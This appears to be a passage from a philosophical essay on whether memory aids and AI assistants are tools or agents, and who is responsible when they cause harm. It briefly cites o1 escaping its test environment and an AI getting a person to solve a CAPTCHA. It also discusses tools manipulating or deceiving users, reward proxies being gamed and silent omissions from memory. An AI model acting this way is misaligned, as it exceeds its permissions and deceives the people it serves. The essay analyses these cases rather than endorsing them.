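The benefits can also last beyond a single list. *Metamemory*, a review of memory strategies, describes a study by Wagner and colleagues in which training in the method significantly improved recall and made memories more durable. *Delaying memory decline* mentions that the method also helped students in an endocrinology class. Training with other mental images has similar effects. In *Mnemonic-trained brain tuning to a regular odd-even pattern subserves digit memory*, children spent 22 days learning to turn digits into images, as champion memorisers do. Their short-term memory improved, but mostly for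 the kind of material they had practised.

Mnemonic training also alters the brain, so an implant is not different merely because it acts on the brain directly. Ondřej cites Dresler and colleagues' finding that mnemonic training can reorganise large-scale brain networks, and Wagner and colleagues found stronger connections between the hippocampus and the cortex. In the children, brain activity settled into a regular alternation between digits in odd and even positions, and the strength of this pattern predicted how much each child improved. An imagined staircase can therefore help explain a lasting change in someone's brain, but the agent is still the person who imagines climbing it, not the staircase.

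Conversely, failing to help doesn't make an aid any less of an agent. Ezzyat and colleagues' system did the same sensing, estimating and stimulating in the patients it didn't help as in those it did, so if it was an agent in one group, it was an agent in both. Likewise, a secretary is still an agent if her employer ignores all her reminders.

### A given goal and a learned means

A card that comes up on the right day helps the learner equally whether a fixed rule, a fitted model or a learned policy chose the day. The result doesn't always show which one was used. A model with a target for recall can produce SM-2's intervals, the Leitner system is half-life regression with weights chosen by hand, and Upadhyay and colleagues report that their learned policies performed about as well as mathematically derived ones on problems simple enough for both methods. So if only one of these schedulers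 is an agent, the help it gives the learner can't be what makes it one.

Learning does affect the means. Wozniak decided how SM-2 would respond to a wrong answer, but nobody decided that the learned policy would favour easy words. That pattern came from the results of the policy's choices in training. The researchers set the goal before training began. They wanted students to do well in a test, so they made test results the reward. Training could show that easy words were worth more reviews, but not that the test was a poor measure of knowing a language.

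Butlin considers this enough for agency. Someone who thinks an agent needs goals of its own would see only a more elaborate way of serving the researchers' goal. Both descriptions fit everything the scheduler has done so far, so we need a case where they would lead us to expect different behavior.

Suppose the researchers changed the reward so that hard words counted for much more, and then continued the training. If the scheduler soon moved its reviews to the hard words, this would support the view that it has no goal of its own. It would have favoured easy words only as a means of earning the reward, and its goal would be whatever the researchers specified.

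Suppose the scheduler kept favouring easy words even though this reduced its reward. That alone wouldn't show much, since a network may keep an old habit because the new training was too short. But if the researchers limited the number of easy words per day, and the scheduler responded by moving them to days with room under the limit, the habit would look much more like a goal. The scheduler would be finding new ways to achieve something that nobody had asked for and that the reward now discouraged, which would count in favour of saying that the goal was its own.

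Upadhyay and colleagues trained their flashcard policy for a single reward, so we can't tell from their results which of these would happen. The first seems much more likely, because training makes rewarded choices more frequent. Even the second wouldn't satisfy Barandiaran and colleagues, since the scheduler would still have no stake in the easy words.

The same question could arise for implants. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation* suggests that stimulation patterns that adjust over time might give longer-lasting benefits. An implant could make these adjustments by learning which pulses raise its classifier's estimate of recall, because that estimate is available immediately, while actual recall can only be tested later. But the classifiers in Ezzyat and colleagues' trial were right only 61 per cent of the time when they compared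 two words, so they could often mistake other brain activity for successful learning. An implant that learned to produce such activity would get better at meeting its designers' goal without improving the patient's memory.

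## Whether an intelligent system can remain a tool

Flashcard schedulers and memory implants each do one narrow job, and hardly anyone would call them intelligent. AI assistants can do far more. Some researchers think agents will displace all other kinds of highly intelligent system. Others have proposed systems that would know a great deal and give excellent advice but never act on it. If such systems are possible, a memory aid could remain a tool however intelligent it became.

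### Measuring intelligence by results

One well-known mathematical definition of intelligence includes agency. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed experts' definitions of human intelligence into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then turned this into a formula.

In each round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar if she is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change her guess.

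For each environment, written μ, Legg and Hutter take the total reward that an agent with policy π can expect, V(π, μ). They consider only environments in which this total can't exceed 1. The agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of the totals over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

K(μ), the complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an agent gains most from doing well in simple environments.

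Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earned 0.9 in the simpler one and 0.4 in the more complex one would score 0.9/8 + 0.4/32 = 0.125. A specialist that earned nothing in the simpler one and the maximum of 1 in the more complex one would score only about 0.03. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter expect a very low score for Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which could only play chess.

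The weights favour agents that prefer simple explanations. People who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula also fits and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this appeal to simplicity. The weights also make the score impossible to calculate exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test difficult to build.

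A notebook could be a perfect store of facts, containing every address its owner will ever need. Legg and Hutter discuss a 1921 definition of intelligence that includes the knowledge someone possesses, and they ask whether a library would then be intelligent. They think knowledge isn't enough, because a system must also be able to use it for some purpose. Their formula scores π, a rule for choosing actions. A notebook has no such rule, so it has no score until someone adds a way of choosing, for example by connecting it to a program that receives a question and picks an entry to return. If we counted doing nothing as an action, the notebook would earn rewards only in environments that reward inaction.

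A system that relies on memory can score highly on this measure once it has a rule for using what is stored. Legg and Hutter answer Block's objection about lookup tables by saying they don't care whether an agent succeeds by a clever algorithm or by looking up its answers in a gigantic table, as long as it succeeds in enough environments.

The formula assumes an agent, so it does not show that intelligence requires agency. The agency it assumes is also slight. An answer to a question counts as an action, and a program that only prints the digits of a number would qualify as an agent, though not an intelligent one. The agent's goal comes from outside, since the environment issues the rewards. Legg and Hutter allow that something might be intelligent without any objective, but say its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences.

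They do object to purely passive tests, such as one that asks for the next letter after a, d, g, j, because the test-taker's answers don't affect later questions. Success in the real world, they say, takes more than "an insightful spectator". But if a person who always follows a program's advice counts as part of the environment, their formula can't distinguish that program from one that acts directly, since both send the same signals and earn the same rewards. A system that only gave advice could therefore score very highly.

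### Karnofsky's proposal for tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people should build AI that remains a tool. The institute wanted to work out how to give a superhuman AI safe goals, and Karnofsky thought it had overlooked this safer possibility. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can follow that route, ignore it, or change the settings and look at another.

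Karnofsky describes tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given their data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the action's likely effects and other good options, while an agent carries out the action. Since a tool has no instruction to maximise anything by what it displays, he sees no reason to expect it to deceive its user. To the objection that a tool would have to act to collect data, he replies that it could take its existing data as fixed and recommend collecting more.

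The distinction is less clear for a memory aid than for a route planner, where displaying a route is clearly different from driving it. Suppose a program calculates which reminder is most likely to get a woman to take her tablets, and then displays that reminder. Although it has only displayed a line of text, it has carried out the action it calculated, so it is an agent by Karnofsky's definition. To be a tool, it would have to show her the calculation instead, for example that she takes nine tablets in ten after an evening reminder and six in ten after a morning one, and let her choose.

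The Remembrance Agent counts as a tool despite its name. It offers matches for the user to consider, and it chooses them without regard to what she does next.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that the tool's second step is much harder than it sounds. If someone asks a chess computer why she should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible moves. A summary must omit nearly all of it, so the program needs a standard for choosing what to say. If the standard is how accurately she understands the plan, the program is choosing its words for their effect on her. If it is instead how good the eventual outcome is, the best choice may sometimes be a false statement.

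This is a serious difficulty for a tool that has to explain a complicated plan, but it doesn't affect every system that selects information. An assistant with ten thousand notes can't display them all, but it could choose a few by counting shared words, as the Remembrance Agent does. But a program that chose whichever notes made its user most likely to take her tablets might learn to frighten her. A memory aid can therefore select and summarise without manipulating anyone, provided its standard of selection ignores its effect on the reader, though this also means it can't detect when its suggestions are useless.

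Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that practically all existing software can run as a tool and usually does. He argued that people see the small part of software that advises them and overlook the rest, such as the software that adjusts a car's fuel mixture or rearranges a computer's working memory without anyone's approval. He accepted that advisory systems might turn out to be the best approach, but denied that they would remove the need for AI safety specialists.

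### Whether agents will win

Even if people can build intelligent tools, they may prefer agents. Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people use a map because they want to get to their destination, preferably without having to drive. Requiring a person to approve each step also slows the process down. If her checks take half the time of every decision, improving the program can at most double the overall speed. She may also make the results worse. In chess played by teams of people and programs, the people at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, Gwern says, teams often lost because of human mistakes, including clicking in the wrong place.

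Memory aids are under even stronger pressure to act without being asked. An aid that waits for a question depends on its user remembering to ask, which was Maes's argument against relying only on direct manipulation. Asking for approval first doesn't solve the problem either, because the question "Shall I remind you about your tablets?" is itself a reminder.

Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A program that chooses its own examples learns more from each one than a program that has to take what it is given. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, and it became better than any human player only after playing against itself. Experts also avoid the worst mistakes, so a program that learns only from records of their behaviour may never learn what those mistakes lead to.

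Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. An agent can choose only to communicate, as a tool does, so it can match the tool when acting doesn't help and do better when it does. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to hold back. A program that experiments with reminders at different hours may cause its user to miss several tablets before it settles on the hour she originally chose. The proof also concerns only performance, so someone who prefers tools because they are safer can accept it and still prefer them.

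Many of Gwern's other examples are actions only in a weak sense, such as a network's choice of which part of its input to focus on, how long to keep computing, and which entry in an external memory to read. These choices do make systems more capable, but Karnofsky's tool could make all of them before it showed anyone a result. Gwern would reply that there is no sharp boundary between a program and its surroundings. Google Maps only displays routes, yet so many drivers follow them that the program changes the traffic it is predicting. This is a good reason to doubt that tools are harmless, but it doesn't make the program an agent, since a printed timetable also affects which trains people take and is not an agent.

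Language models provide evidence for both sides of the question of whether an intelligent system can remain a tool. They acquire much of their ability by predicting text from a fixed collection, so a system can evidently learn a great deal without acting. But Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents after learning only to predict text. A system that nobody trained to act can still describe what an agent would do next, and another program can then carry out that action.

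Eric Drexler took a more optimistic view of tools in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In his model, a comprehensive collection of AI services provides general intelligence without a single general agent. According to Gwern's summary, Drexler expects narrow tools to win out economically despite the benefits of agency. But *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he says he takes the importance of concerns about agents for granted. A memory aid built on his model might use one service to transcribe conversations, another to search them, and a third to predict what its user will forget. None of these services need be an agent, but something has to combine them, and a program that does so without the user may be one.

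*Tools want to become agents* gives another reason to doubt that an intelligent system can remain a tool. If someone asks a capable tool for the best plan within her means, the best plan may be to let the tool act for her, since it is one of those means. For example, a program that is asked how its user can remember her tablets might recommend that she let it send the reminders. The title exaggerates, because the program needn't want anything and she can refuse. But she has a good reason to accept, so tools may become agents because people take their advice.

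The idea of intelligence without agency has survived these arguments. In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", a non-agentic system that would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals in it. Such a system could be very good at judging what people forget. If a woman asked whether she had taken her tablet, it might answer that there was a 90 per cent chance she had missed it. But it couldn't remind her unless something prompted it. A simple timer could do this by putting the question to it every hour and ringing a bell whenever the probability of a missed tablet was above 80 per cent. The combined device would work much like a thermostat with a very intelligent sensor. All its intelligence would be in the part that answers questions, and whatever agency it had would come from connecting that part to a timer and a bell.

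### Memory modules inside agents

Developers more often attach a memory to an agent. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and it doesn't learn from a conversation the way it learned during training. An agent built on a language model therefore usually keeps notes in a separate store, which a memory module manages.

In a common design, the memory module writes notes, selects which to keep, and later retrieves them. Suppose a woman mentions to her assistant, during a long conversation about a holiday, that she now takes her tablets in the morning. Afterwards the module prompts a language model to list any facts from the conversation worth keeping, and the model writes "takes tablets in the morning". The module then searches its stored notes for similar ones and finds "takes tablets at 8 p.m." It gives both notes to the model, which can add the new one, leave the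 stored notes unchanged, or, as it should here, replace the old note with the new one.

A week later, she asks the assistant to plan her Tuesday. The module compares her request with each note, much as the Remembrance Agent did, but its lists of numbers represent meaning instead of word counts, so it can match "medicine" with "tablets". It then adds the closest few notes to the model's input. But a request about Tuesday may not be close enough to a note about tablets for the module to retrieve it, and the assistant may then fill her morning with meetings. Ferreira (2026) similarly says in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that a memory system can store facts without detecting when they matter.

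A module that only finds the closest notes is at most part of an agent. It runs when the assistant calls it and does nothing between calls, so it doesn't meet Franklin and Graesser's requirement that an agent act over time. The assistant uses the module as Inga uses her stored memories to get to the museum.

The case is harder when the module also chooses what to keep, because each note it writes or deletes can change what the assistant does months later. If it always follows the same instruction to list facts worth keeping, it still resembles an alarm in one respect, because it will keep making the same kinds of choices even if they serve the user badly. But developers could train it with rewards for how well later conversations go. It would then learn from the effects of its own choices, which Butlin regards as enough for agency.

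Suppose the module has room for one more note and can record either that the user likes short answers or that she is allergic to penicillin. Her preference would improve 40 of the next 100 conversations, and her allergy would matter in only one. A module rewarded for the number of conversations that go well will learn to keep the preference. Nobody programmed it to treat allergies as unimportant, just as nobody programmed the flashcard policy of Upadhyay and colleagues to favour easy words. The developers could give the allergy more weight, but only if they thought of it beforehand.

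On Butlin's account, then, the trained module could be both an agent and part of a larger one, like an employee in a company. Its user might never learn what it had left out, because nothing in her records would show the omission. The module could instead work as Karnofsky describes, proposing each change for her to approve. She would then control her own records, but she would probably soon tire of approving dozens of notes a day.

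### A line or a scale

If one assistant can contain both tools and agents, it may be a mistake to look for a single line between them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a scale of autonomy, which it defines as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's abilities.

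They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They use "intention" loosely, for whatever prompts an action. A program that can use only a calculator has little agency, but a lot of autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. A program that can use many tools but keeps asking its user what she prefers has more agency than the calculator program and less autonomy.

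Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role. To show that an agent's abilities don't determine its level, they imagine one that has the same model and tools at every level and is always asked to help someone understand how generative AI has affected the American economy. At the lowest level, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises a report when she clicks a button. At the second, the agent drafts a plan, she edits it, and they divide the work, though she can take over any task. At the third, she can pause the agent and request changes but may be unable to take control. At the top two, she only approves or observes.

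Here is how the same levels might apply to an assistant that looks after its user's appointments.

| Level | User's role | What the assistant might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Finds old notes and free times while she plans her week |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, which she edits, and makes some of the bookings |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and books the week, asking for her preferences as it goes |
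| 4 | Approver | Does all the work but waits for her agreement to certain steps |
| 5 | Observer | Books, moves and cancels appointments while she can look on |

A single level of autonomy may not describe a whole assistant. An assistant that never sends a message without permission could still save and delete notes about its user without telling her. She would be an approver of its messages and at most an observer of its memory. Feng and colleagues' framework can describe this assistant only if we apply it to each kind of action separately.

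Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, object to treating autonomy as a scale. They examined eleven frameworks, mostly from governments and international bodies, including the European Union's AI Act, which refers to systems with "varying levels of autonomy". Osmond and Jego argue that autonomy depends on how engineers have built a system. A language model on its own takes in text, produces an answer and stops. In an agent, a program runs the model in a loop. The model chooses a step, the program carries it out with a tool and returns the result, and the model chooses the next step. They say that even the most advanced model has no agency if people use it only to write text, while an older and smaller one is "highly agentic" if it runs in a loop and can change a database.

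The loop makes a large difference, and official definitions that focus on how advanced a model is leave it out. But the phrase "highly agentic" already implies that agency comes in degrees. So does Osmond and Jego's definition of agentic AI, which requires "minimal human intervention". Their view is easy to combine with Feng and colleagues' scale. A system either has a loop or doesn't, and if it has one, its developers can choose how much to involve the user in it. A loop alone also doesn't make a system an agent, since a thermostat has one.

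Osmond and Jego are more persuasive about definitions based on the number of agents. They report that the European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU regulator, reserves the term "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several smaller agents. By that definition, one program that could read a woman's messages, move her appointments and pay her bills would not be agentic AI. If its developers divided it into a calendar agent and a payment agent under a coordinator, it would become agentic AI without gaining any new abilities. The number of agents depends on how engineers organised the system, so it is a poor guide to what the system can do to its user's money.

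Ferreira, of Wyrde AI, proposes that an agent must perceive its situation, have some commitment, weigh what matters at the moment, keep within limits on what it may do, and revise its behaviour in light of what happens next. On this view, a system that lacks any of the five isn't an agent, however capable it is. Once a system has all five to some extent, how much of an agent it is depends on how fully it has each.

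The weighing is the most unusual requirement. Ferreira describes an assistant that detects three things at almost the same time: a critical warning from its user's workplace, a burst of family messages about a school event, and a sign that the user hasn't moved for hours. The assistant should raise the warning now, mention the lack of movement at the next pause, and summarise the messages later. If the messages said that one of the children was on the way to hospital, they should come first. An assistant that interrupted the user three times would fail even though it had detected everything. Ferreira calls this the activation problem, and it is central to reminders because their value depends on when they appear.

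An alarm fails Ferreira's test because it does no weighing. The two-week reminder program is harder to classify. It records missed tablets, has a fixed aim, keeps to two permitted times and changes its behaviour after the trial. It still seems to fall short because it never compares the importance of the tablets with anything else, although Kenton and colleagues' definition counts it as an agent during the trial. But Ferreira requires each element only "at least in part", and someone could argue that comparing two weekly totals is a crude form of weighing. Ferreira's paper reports no experiments, so it gives no tested example of how little weighing would be enough.

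### One model in two settings

Under these definitions, the same AI model can be a tool at one time and part of an agent at another. Suppose a woman asks an assistant in a chat window when she should take her tablets. The model suggests mornings and does nothing more until she types again. It has done what Karnofsky wanted by giving her a recommendation she can follow or ignore.

She then switches on a feature that lets the assistant work in the background. Every hour, a program starts the same model and gives it her calendar, her notes and a list of things it may do, such as sending her a message or moving a meeting. While she is asleep, the model finds a meeting at the time she usually takes her tablets and chooses to move it. The program moves the meeting and returns a reply from a colleague who can't make the new time, so the model chooses another time. The timer, the loop and the permissions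 are new, but the model is no more intelligent than before, so it makes more sense to ask whether this arrangement is an agent than whether the model is.

The model's training may still matter. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AIs become more driven and behave more like agents as companies train them to be more effective. In one of its examples, OpenAI's model o1 broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. In another, an OpenAI model came up with a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out.

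These cases suggest that a model with a task and some permissions may use those permissions in ways that nobody planned. They don't show that a model in a chat window is secretly pursuing anything. The o1 case, for instance, depended on the model having a way to act on its surroundings. The woman with the tablets could have had a year of helpful conversations with her assistant and still have little idea what it would do with her calendar.

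## Who is responsible when a memory aid or an AI agent does harm

An assistant that manages meetings and reminders can move the wrong meeting or leave out an important reminder. Shneiderman feared that calling such programs agents would lead people to blame the computer. Whether the word "agent" shifts responsibility depends partly on what we mean by responsibility. A person can be responsible for a harm in the sense that she is properly open to blame for it, or in the sense that she has to repair it, usually by paying. She can be responsible in one sense but not the other. If a woman's dog slips a sound lead and bites a postman, she may owe him compensation although she did nothing wrong.

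Responsibility can include a duty to act in the future as well as fault for a past accident, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. A company might not be to blame for the first failure of its reminder program but still have a duty to prevent the next one.

### One missed tablet, three causes

Suppose a patient takes a tablet every evening to prevent seizures. She misses it one Thursday, and on Friday she has a seizure, falls and breaks her wrist. The memory aid she relied on could have been a notebook, an alarm or an AI assistant.

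If the memory aid was a notebook, the patient ticked off each tablet as she took it. Wednesday's tick strayed over the line, and on Thursday she misread it and thought she had already taken that day's tablet. She both made the mark and read it. The manufacturer could foresee that people would misread their own handwriting, but could do little about it except print wider lines. "Blame" is a harsh word for misreading a tick, and the patient owes nobody compensation, since she is the one who was hurt. If her son had been keeping the notebook for her, he might deserve some blame. West's idea that the actor is whoever formed the link works well here.

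If it was an alarm, responsibility depends largely on why it didn't ring. She may have set it for eight in the morning instead of the evening. The speaker may have been faulty, which she couldn't have known but the maker could have tested for. Or the company that supplies her phone's software may have sent an overnight update that silenced every alarm. She could have foreseen that phones sometimes fail and set a second alarm, but few people would say the broken wrist was her fault because she didn't.

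Responsibility is harder to assign in the case of the assistant. It reminded her to take her tablet at eight every evening and learned from her responses. On Thursdays she had choir practice, so she dismissed the reminder and took the tablet when she got home. After two months of dismissals, the assistant stopped sending the Thursday reminder. Then one week the choir didn't meet, and she stayed at home expecting a reminder that never came.

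The patient knew she was dismissing reminders, but not that this was teaching the assistant to stop giving them. The maker didn't know that she sang in a choir, but it had chosen to have the assistant learn from dismissals, so it should have expected some reminders to be dropped. The provider, the company that ran the assistant for her, had records showing that a daily medicine reminder had changed to six days a week. It could have checked for such changes, or had the assistant ask her before making them.

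| Memory aid | The user | The maker | The provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook | Could have written and read more carefully | Could foresee misreading but hardly prevent it | Had no part after selling it |
| Alarm | Controlled the setting | Controlled the quality of the parts | Controlled the software updates |
| Assistant | Controlled her responses but didn't know their effect | Could foresee that some reminders would stop, but not which | Could have noticed the change and asked her |

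### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when a machine learns as it operates, there may be nobody we can justly hold responsible for what it does. He started from ordinary machines, where we hold the operator responsible if the machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer responsible if it has a flaw. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. Everyone knows roughly what a candle will do, and this knowledge works like an operating manual, giving the user control because he can predict the results of what he does.

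This covers the alarm well. An alarm that the patient set for the wrong hour is like the house fire, and one with a faulty speaker is like the exploding candle.

Matthias thought that learning machines fit neither description. One of his examples was a set of lifts that adjust to the traffic in an office building. Suppose they leave an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lifts have no flaw in the usual sense. They have changed their own settings since they left the factory, so neither the manufacturer nor the building's owner could predict or prevent this particular delay. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, and its designer can't remove them all without stopping it from learning.

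Matthias's argument assumes that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. If nobody has enough control over a learning machine, it is unjust to hold anybody responsible for what it does. Giving up learning machines would close this responsibility gap, but he thought people would be unwilling to, since simpler programs can't manage a busy building or diagnose cancer where there is no pathologist.

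The weak point in this argument is what a person has to foresee. The maker of the assistant couldn't have predicted that this patient would miss her tablet on this Thursday. But a builder who leaves a deep hole unfenced can't predict who will fall in or when, and he is still open to blame because he could have foreseen that kind of accident and easily prevented it. Matthias considered a version of this reply. He said that even if we knew that 97 per cent of lifts ran within 1 per cent of their best performance, this wouldn't guarantee against errors, and so wouldn't help us decide who is responsible. Such a statistic doesn't identify who is at fault, but a manufacturer can use it to work out what to expect, and whether people took reasonable care depends on what they could expect.

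Another of Matthias's examples helps show how much a maker controls. A program that looks for lung cancer can miss a cancer or report one that isn't there. Its designers couldn't prevent every mistake, but they made it err towards false alarms, which do less harm. The maker of a reminder program has a similar choice. Suppose that over a hundred Thursdays the patient would dismiss 95 reminders as unnecessary and miss her tablet without the other five. If the program learns only to avoid dismissals, its best policy is never to remind her, because that avoids all 95. But suppose the maker decides, before the patient starts using the program, that a dismissal counts as one penalty point and a missed tablet as a hundred. Never reminding her then adds up to 500 points and always reminding her to 95, so the program should keep reminding her.

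Matthias allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, but called this "a different point". That point would be most of the patient's complaint. She would say that nobody should sell a medicine reminder that can stop without alerting her, not that the maker should have predicted her choir's timetable.

A gap in responsibility could remain if the maker had taken every reasonable precaution. Suppose the assistant could never drop a medicine reminder, the maker had tested it on thousands of simulated patients, and its instructions were clear. It then learned to word its reminders in a way that made this one patient think she had already taken her tablet, for a reason nobody could have guessed. There might be nobody to blame, as in many accidents that involve no learning. Matthias described a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars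 into a hole during a sandstorm, because he can't see well and his signals take twenty minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible for that loss, and society bears the cost through taxes and insurance. Matthias worried that learning machines would make such cases much more common.

### People who build and release machines

The most direct reply to Matthias is that responsibility doesn't always require control. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, reports that Santoro and colleagues made this reply, and gives as an obvious example strict liability, under which a company has to pay for certain harms even if it couldn't have prevented them. Nagenborg and colleagues argued instead that engineers, as part of their profession, take on responsibility for dangerous products, even products they can't control.

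Strict liability can ensure that someone pays for the broken wrist, but it doesn't show that anyone deserves blame, so it answers only half of Matthias's question. He deliberately discussed moral and legal responsibility together, but his argument from injustice applies much more strongly to blame than to payment. Making a company pay for a harm it couldn't have prevented may be fair if the company profits from the product and can spread the cost among its customers, but resenting its engineers for that harm would not be fair.

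Johnson thinks the idea of a responsibility gap rests on mistakes about responsibility and about how technology develops. She objects that people who predict the gap seem to think a machine's nature settles who is responsible for it, when people could develop practices that keep human beings responsible. She also says their claim is about future machines, which isn't quite fair to Matthias, who said that lifts of this sort were already in regular use. But her point about practices applies to present machines as well as future ones. According to *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents*, if someone releases agents for which no person can fairly answer, that will be because people have chosen to trust the learning algorithm and to do without the practices that would make somebody responsible.

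This argument moves our attention from the Thursday when the assistant stayed silent to a company's earlier decision to release it. People did have control then, because they could have tested the assistant for longer, kept medicines out of its learning, or not sold it. If their decision was careless, they can be blamed for the results, even though they couldn't have predicted them in detail. If it was reasonable, because the assistant prevented far more missed tablets than it caused, it is harder to see what they did wrong. The argument therefore shows that there is always a human decision to examine, though that decision may have been reasonable.

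*Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts* (Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, 2012) discusses "The Rules", a set of principles that over fifty people from nine countries had signed by then. Under these principles, people who design, develop or deploy a computing artifact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. They share this responsibility with people who knowingly use it. Sharing does not reduce anyone's part, because responsibility "is not a zero-sum game".

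Under The Rules, the maker of the assistant couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that the provider should have noticed the missing reminders, since both should have done better. This is a sensible answer to the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a bad result that nobody seems responsible. It works for blame but not for compensation, because a broken wrist costs the same however many companies contributed, and the more one of them pays, the less the others have to pay.

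The patient is responsible for her use of the assistant only so far as she uses it "knowingly". She knew it was a reminder program, but she didn't know that dismissing a reminder could cancel later ones. The Rules also forbid deceiving users about an artifact or its foreseeable effects, which would cover an advertisement that promised she would never miss a tablet again. Grodzinsky and colleagues find it ironic that most developers disclaim all warranties, even for software that people use as intended.

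The Rules cover only foreseeable effects, so they don't fill the part of Matthias's gap that remains when everyone has been careful. But they do stop people from escaping responsibility through ignorance they could have avoided, because they require a reasonable effort to take account of the people, customs and institutions an artifact will operate among. A maker who never asked how patients deal with reminders away from home couldn't use as an excuse that nobody had foreseen a patient being at choir practice.

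One precaution is to make the assistant ask before it stops a medicine reminder. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 recent philosophy papers on the ethics of AI agents and draws advice from them for software engineers. It recommends deciding in advance which choices an agent must refer to a person, and recording who approved what. If the patient had approved stopping her Thursday reminders, she would have known not to wait for one.

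But an approval transfers responsibility to a person only if they had a real chance to judge what they were approving. Cheong and colleagues ask whether an engineer who approves a very long piece of code written by an agent has meaningful control over it. An assistant that asked for approval too often could shift blame onto a patient who had stopped reading the requests, while giving her little power to prevent harm.

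Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that we should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps, because autonomous machines can relieve people of tragic choices. A daughter may have to choose between upsetting her father every evening by reminding him about tablets he hates and letting him go without them. She might be glad if a machine made that choice. The missed tablet involves no such dilemma, since sending one more reminder would have had almost no downside.

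Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, suggest that much of this debate repeats older disputes about responsibility, especially about how much attitudes such as resentment matter. That seems right in this case. A philosopher who thinks responsibility is chiefly a matter of whom we may resent will see a gap when there is nobody to resent, while someone who cares more about repair and prevention will focus on paying for the broken wrist and fixing the program.

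### Accountability without responsibility

A few writers have considered holding the machine itself responsible. According to Johnson, Hellström suggests that this will become more reasonable as robots get better at learning, because they will respond to praise and blame. The assistant learned from the patient's dismissals, which are a little like blame. But she wasn't blaming it for anything, and it stopped reminding her because it adjusted so readily. Johnson adds that Hellström's case ultimately rests on people's tendency to treat robots as responsible, which doesn't show that robots are.

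Floridi and Sanders (2004) argue in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* that an artificial agent can do good or evil, and so be a moral agent, without having free will, mental states or responsibility. To be an agent, a system must be able to respond to its surroundings, change its own state without an outside stimulus, and change the rules by which its state changes. Whether it meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, the set of features the observer has chosen to consider.

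At the level at which the patient sees her memory aids, the notebook does nothing by itself. The alarm responds to its buttons and rings without anyone touching it, but it never changes its rules. The assistant responds to her, acts without being prompted and changes its own rules, so it is an agent. It is also a moral agent, because what it does can harm her. Floridi and Sanders propose judging such a system by a threshold. For example, if people agree that a reminder program may fail to prompt at most one necessary tablet in a thousand, the program is morally good if it stays within that limit and morally bad if it doesn't.

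Floridi and Sanders call an artificial agent that does harm accountable, by which they mean only that it is the source of the harm. They think responsibility requires more, including the right intentions. In their view, Oedipus was accountable for killing his father and marrying his mother, but not responsible, because he didn't know who they were. Likewise, a search-and-rescue dog can do good without deserving moral credit, because the dog is playing a game. When an artificial agent does harm, people can monitor and modify it, disconnect it, or delete it, but these measures are not punishment.

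This is a reasonable way to talk about where to start repairs. If the assistant was the source of the missed reminder, engineers should look at what it had learned, not at the phone's speaker. But "accountable" is a poor word for this. We usually expect an accountable person to explain their actions and accept the consequences, and on this account the assistant may be unable to do either. A company could exploit the confusion by announcing that it had held its assistant accountable by deleting it, as if that settled what the company owed the patient.

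*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* replies to Floridi and Sanders by looking at the same system from the designer's side. An agent may seem to its user to decide for itself even when its designer can see that it follows a table it can't modify. The paper argues that such an agent is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. This also fits the alarm, whose table has only one line. The argument doesn't apply directly to the assistant, because the assistant changed its table, but its designer still chose what could change the table and in which direction.

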